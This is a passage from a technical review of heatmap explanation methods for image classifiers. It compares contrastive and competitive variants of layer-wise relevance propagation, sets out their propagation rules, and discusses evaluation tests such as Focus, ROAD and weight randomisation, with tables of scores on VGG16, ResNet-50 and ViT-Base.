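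They distrust masking tests as well. In one example, they deleted the 4,000 most relevant pixels from a photograph of a guenon, a kind of monkey. Deleting the pixels chosen by Attribution Equilibrium, which clustered on the face, didn't change the prediction. Deleting those chosen by LRP changed it to "stingray", and deleting random pixels changed it to "shower cap". Random pixels would therefore score better on this test than pixels on the monkey's face.

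Scattered damage to an image disrupts a network more than a single hole does. This is a serious problem for tests that delete pixels one by one, particularly when they compare a grainy heatmap with a smooth one. It matters less for Gu and colleagues' test, where every method gets one square patch of the same size. Nam and Lee instead propose inserting the most relevant pixels into a blank, blurred image and recording how quickly accuracy recovers. Their own heatmap method did best in that test.

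### Mosaics of four photographs

The clearest sign that the initial relevance makes heatmaps class-discriminative comes from Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They joined four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic and explained the class of one of them. Their contrastiveness score is the positive relevance in that photograph minus the relevance in the other three, divided by the total, with an allowance if another photograph shows a similar class. With no similar classes, a heatmap with 70% of its relevance in the right quarter scores 0.4, and one with half or less scores zero.

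A second score, local consistency, involves masking pixels in ten steps, chosen by input times gradient. It is high if the heatmap changes in step with the network's output and if its relevance lies on influential pixels. They multiply the two scores for each example to get an overall score. The averages on ImageNet were:

| Heatmap, by network | Local consistency | Contrastiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
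| VGG16: z+ rule | 0.318 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| VGG16: CLRP | 0.300 | 0.407 | 0.120 |
| VGG16: Guided Grad-CAM | 0.281 | 0.665 | 0.207 |
| VGG16: absLRP | 0.396 | 0.676 | 0.272 |
| ResNet-50: CLRP | 0.358 | 0.792 | 0.283 |
| ResNet-50: Guided Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.523 | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50: absLRP | 0.361 | 0.750 | 0.272 |

CLRP raises contrastiveness on VGG16 from almost zero to 0.407 and loses little local consistency. On Pascal VOC, contrastiveness rises from 0.009 to 0.398. However, most of the photographs in a mosaic show unrelated things, so the test measures how well a method distinguishes a teddy bear from a zucchini more than how well it distinguishes one bird from another.

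The last method, absLRP, is Vukadin and colleagues' own, and it too has a contrastive start. It gives 1 to the target and $-1/N$ to each other class, where $N$ is the number of classes, so its initial relevance is almost a rescaled version of CLRP1's. The new part is the propagation rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{|z_j| + \varepsilon}\, R_j.$$

In absLRP, the numerator contains only positive contributions, as in the z+ rule, but the denominator is the absolute value of the neuron's whole sum, including negative contributions. Suppose two hidden neurons have equal relevance and each has an output of 1, one from contributions of 2 and −1 and the other from 6 and −5. The z+ rule gives the two inputs with positive contributions equal relevance, but absLRP gives the second three times as much as the first. absLRP doesn't conserve relevance, since the second neuron passes on six times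 what it received.

A contrastive start helps on both VGG16 and ResNet-50. The new rule more than doubles CLRP's overall score on VGG16, but a significance test found no significant difference between the two methods on ResNet-50.

A contrastive start can also worsen results under a different rule, relative attributing propagation (RAP), which ranks neurons by the size of their influence, whether positive or negative. On VGG16, the contrastive start raised RAP's contrastiveness from 0.202 to 0.542 but cut its local consistency from 0.383 to 0.106. Its overall score fell from 0.097 to 0.053.

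Vukadin and colleagues designed both absLRP and the overall score, so their results on existing measures are a useful check. The Focus measure also uses mosaics, but with two photographs of the target class, and records the share of positive relevance that falls on them. ROAD deletes pixels, fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels and measures the network's remaining performance. On VGG16 and ImageNet:

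| Measure | Better | z+ rule | CLRP | absLRP | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Higher | 0.506 | 0.833 | 0.885 | 0.886 |
| ROAD, most relevant pixels first | Lower | 0.199 | 0.229 | 0.184 | 0.177 |
| ROAD, least relevant pixels first | Higher | 0.762 | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0.818 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | Lower | 0.126 | 0.167 | 0.230 | 0.130 |

A uniform heatmap, which explains nothing, has a Focus score of 0.5. The z+ rule scores barely higher, and CLRP scores far higher. But deleting CLRP's most relevant pixels does less damage than deleting those of the z+ rule. This is expected, since contrast can remove features that the target's score depends on, such as the zebra's legs. CLRP is better than the z+ rule at identifying the least relevant pixels, and somewhat more sensitive to small changes in the input. On ResNet-50, CLRP scored 0.96 on Focus and had the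 lowest average in the ROAD test that deletes the most relevant pixels first, though its lead over absLRP there wasn't statistically reliable.

Vukadin and colleagues criticise these measures too. A heatmap that marks one central pixel in each correct photograph gets the same perfect Focus score as one that fills both photographs. Deletion tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so two heatmaps with very different values can score the same. A constant heatmap is perfectly insensitive to changes in the input, even though it explains nothing.

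### Transformers and recent comparisons

Vukadin and colleagues also applied absLRP, with its contrastive start that penalises all other classes equally, to ViT-Base, a transformer that divides an image into square patches. absLRP had the best overall score on ImageNet, 0.075, compared with 0.047 for HiResCAM, a gradient-based method related to Grad-CAM. But it separated classes less well than HiResCAM, with a contrastiveness of 0.564 compared with 0.821 and a Focus score of 0.826 compared with 0.913.

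They suggest trying other contrastive starts for transformers. SGLRP's weights would be an obvious candidate, but the baselines on ViT-Base were attention-based and CAM methods and did not include CLRP or SGLRP.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) includes the epsilon and gamma rules and AttnLRP among its methods. In its pointing game, the epsilon rule scores 0.604, the gamma rule 0.591 and the ordinary gradient 0.360. The differences between these scores reflect the propagation rules, so they don't measure what a contrastive initial relevance would add.

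Nam and Lee and Vukadin and colleagues don't include SLRP in their comparisons. Jung and colleagues mention quantitative tests of SLRP in their abstract but give no scores there. The second-hand results on road accidents concern a different kind of data, so they can't fill that gap.

### Competition between classes and randomised weights

The weight-randomisation test, which Sixt and colleagues also used, is a sanity check for heatmaps. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) argue that many methods fail it because they use information from only one class. Gupta and Arora propose a competition between classes instead.

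The competitive method computes a heatmap for every class. It keeps a pixel with positive relevance for the target class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher value, and a pixel with negative relevance only if no other class gives it a lower one. It sets all other pixels to zero. The method has versions for input times gradient and for LRP. The LRP version is abbreviated CLRP, for competitive LRP, and is unrelated to contrastive LRP.

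In the zebra example, stripes stay in the zebra's heatmap and the trunk stays in the elephant's. Legs have a relevance of 3 for both animals and the rule accepts ties, so they stay in both heatmaps. The car's heatmap is blank because legs have a higher relevance for the animals. This seems more sensible than the CLRP1 and SGLRP heatmaps, which mark the legs as evidence for a car. But the rule is abrupt, because the legs would disappear from the zebra's heatmap if their relevance for the elephant rose to 3.01.

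No choice of initial relevance can reproduce this method, because the initial relevance fixes one set of weights for the whole image, while the winning class can differ from pixel to pixel. The method also needs a separate heatmap for every class, which takes 1,000 backward passes on ImageNet, compared with one for CLRP1 and SGLRP.

When Gupta and Arora randomised any layer of VGG-19, the heatmap from the competitive version of input times gradient became almost blank, while the ordinary version still showed the bird in the photograph. On VGG-16, they randomised the weights in stages from the top layer down. Plain LRP still showed the bird's shape after several stages, and the competitive version removed much of it. Gupta and Arora judged all these results by eye.

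If the heatmap goes blank when the weights are random, that doesn't tell us whether the trained network's heatmap is right, because the competition would blank out almost any heatmap under these conditions. With random weights and 1,000 classes, each class is equally likely to have the highest value at a given pixel. The target therefore has the highest value at about one pixel in 1,000, and the lowest at about as many.

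Gupta and Arora discuss why competition between classes does little damage to the heatmaps of trained networks. If each class concentrated its relevance on a fifth of the pixels, two classes would compete for only 4% of them. But that calculation includes only one competing class. With 999 competing classes marking pixels independently, about 200 would compete for each pixel. Gupta and Arora also rely on the predicted class having a much larger logit than the others, perhaps two or four times as large. In the castle photograph, the logit for "castle" was only 16% higher than for "church".

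For their other check, they trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until it predicted those labels with over 98% accuracy. The ordinary heatmap for a "3" still showed the digit, but the competitive one didn't. The ordinary heatmap may not have been wrong, because a network can memorise random labels only by telling the images apart, and these images differ only in the strokes of the digits.

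Gupta and Arora say in a footnote that they also tried gradients of the softmax outputs and that these "did not yield good methods". This isn't direct evidence against SGLRP, which uses the softmax gradient only on the output layer and LRP's rules below it.

CLRP1 and SGLRP should behave differently from the other methods when the weights are random. As with the orchid target, rescaling would make any remaining positive relevance look strong, so the test would need to check whether their heatmaps still resembled the bird. A similarity score between the heatmaps before and after randomisation could measure this, but neither Gu and colleagues nor Iwana and colleagues included such a test.
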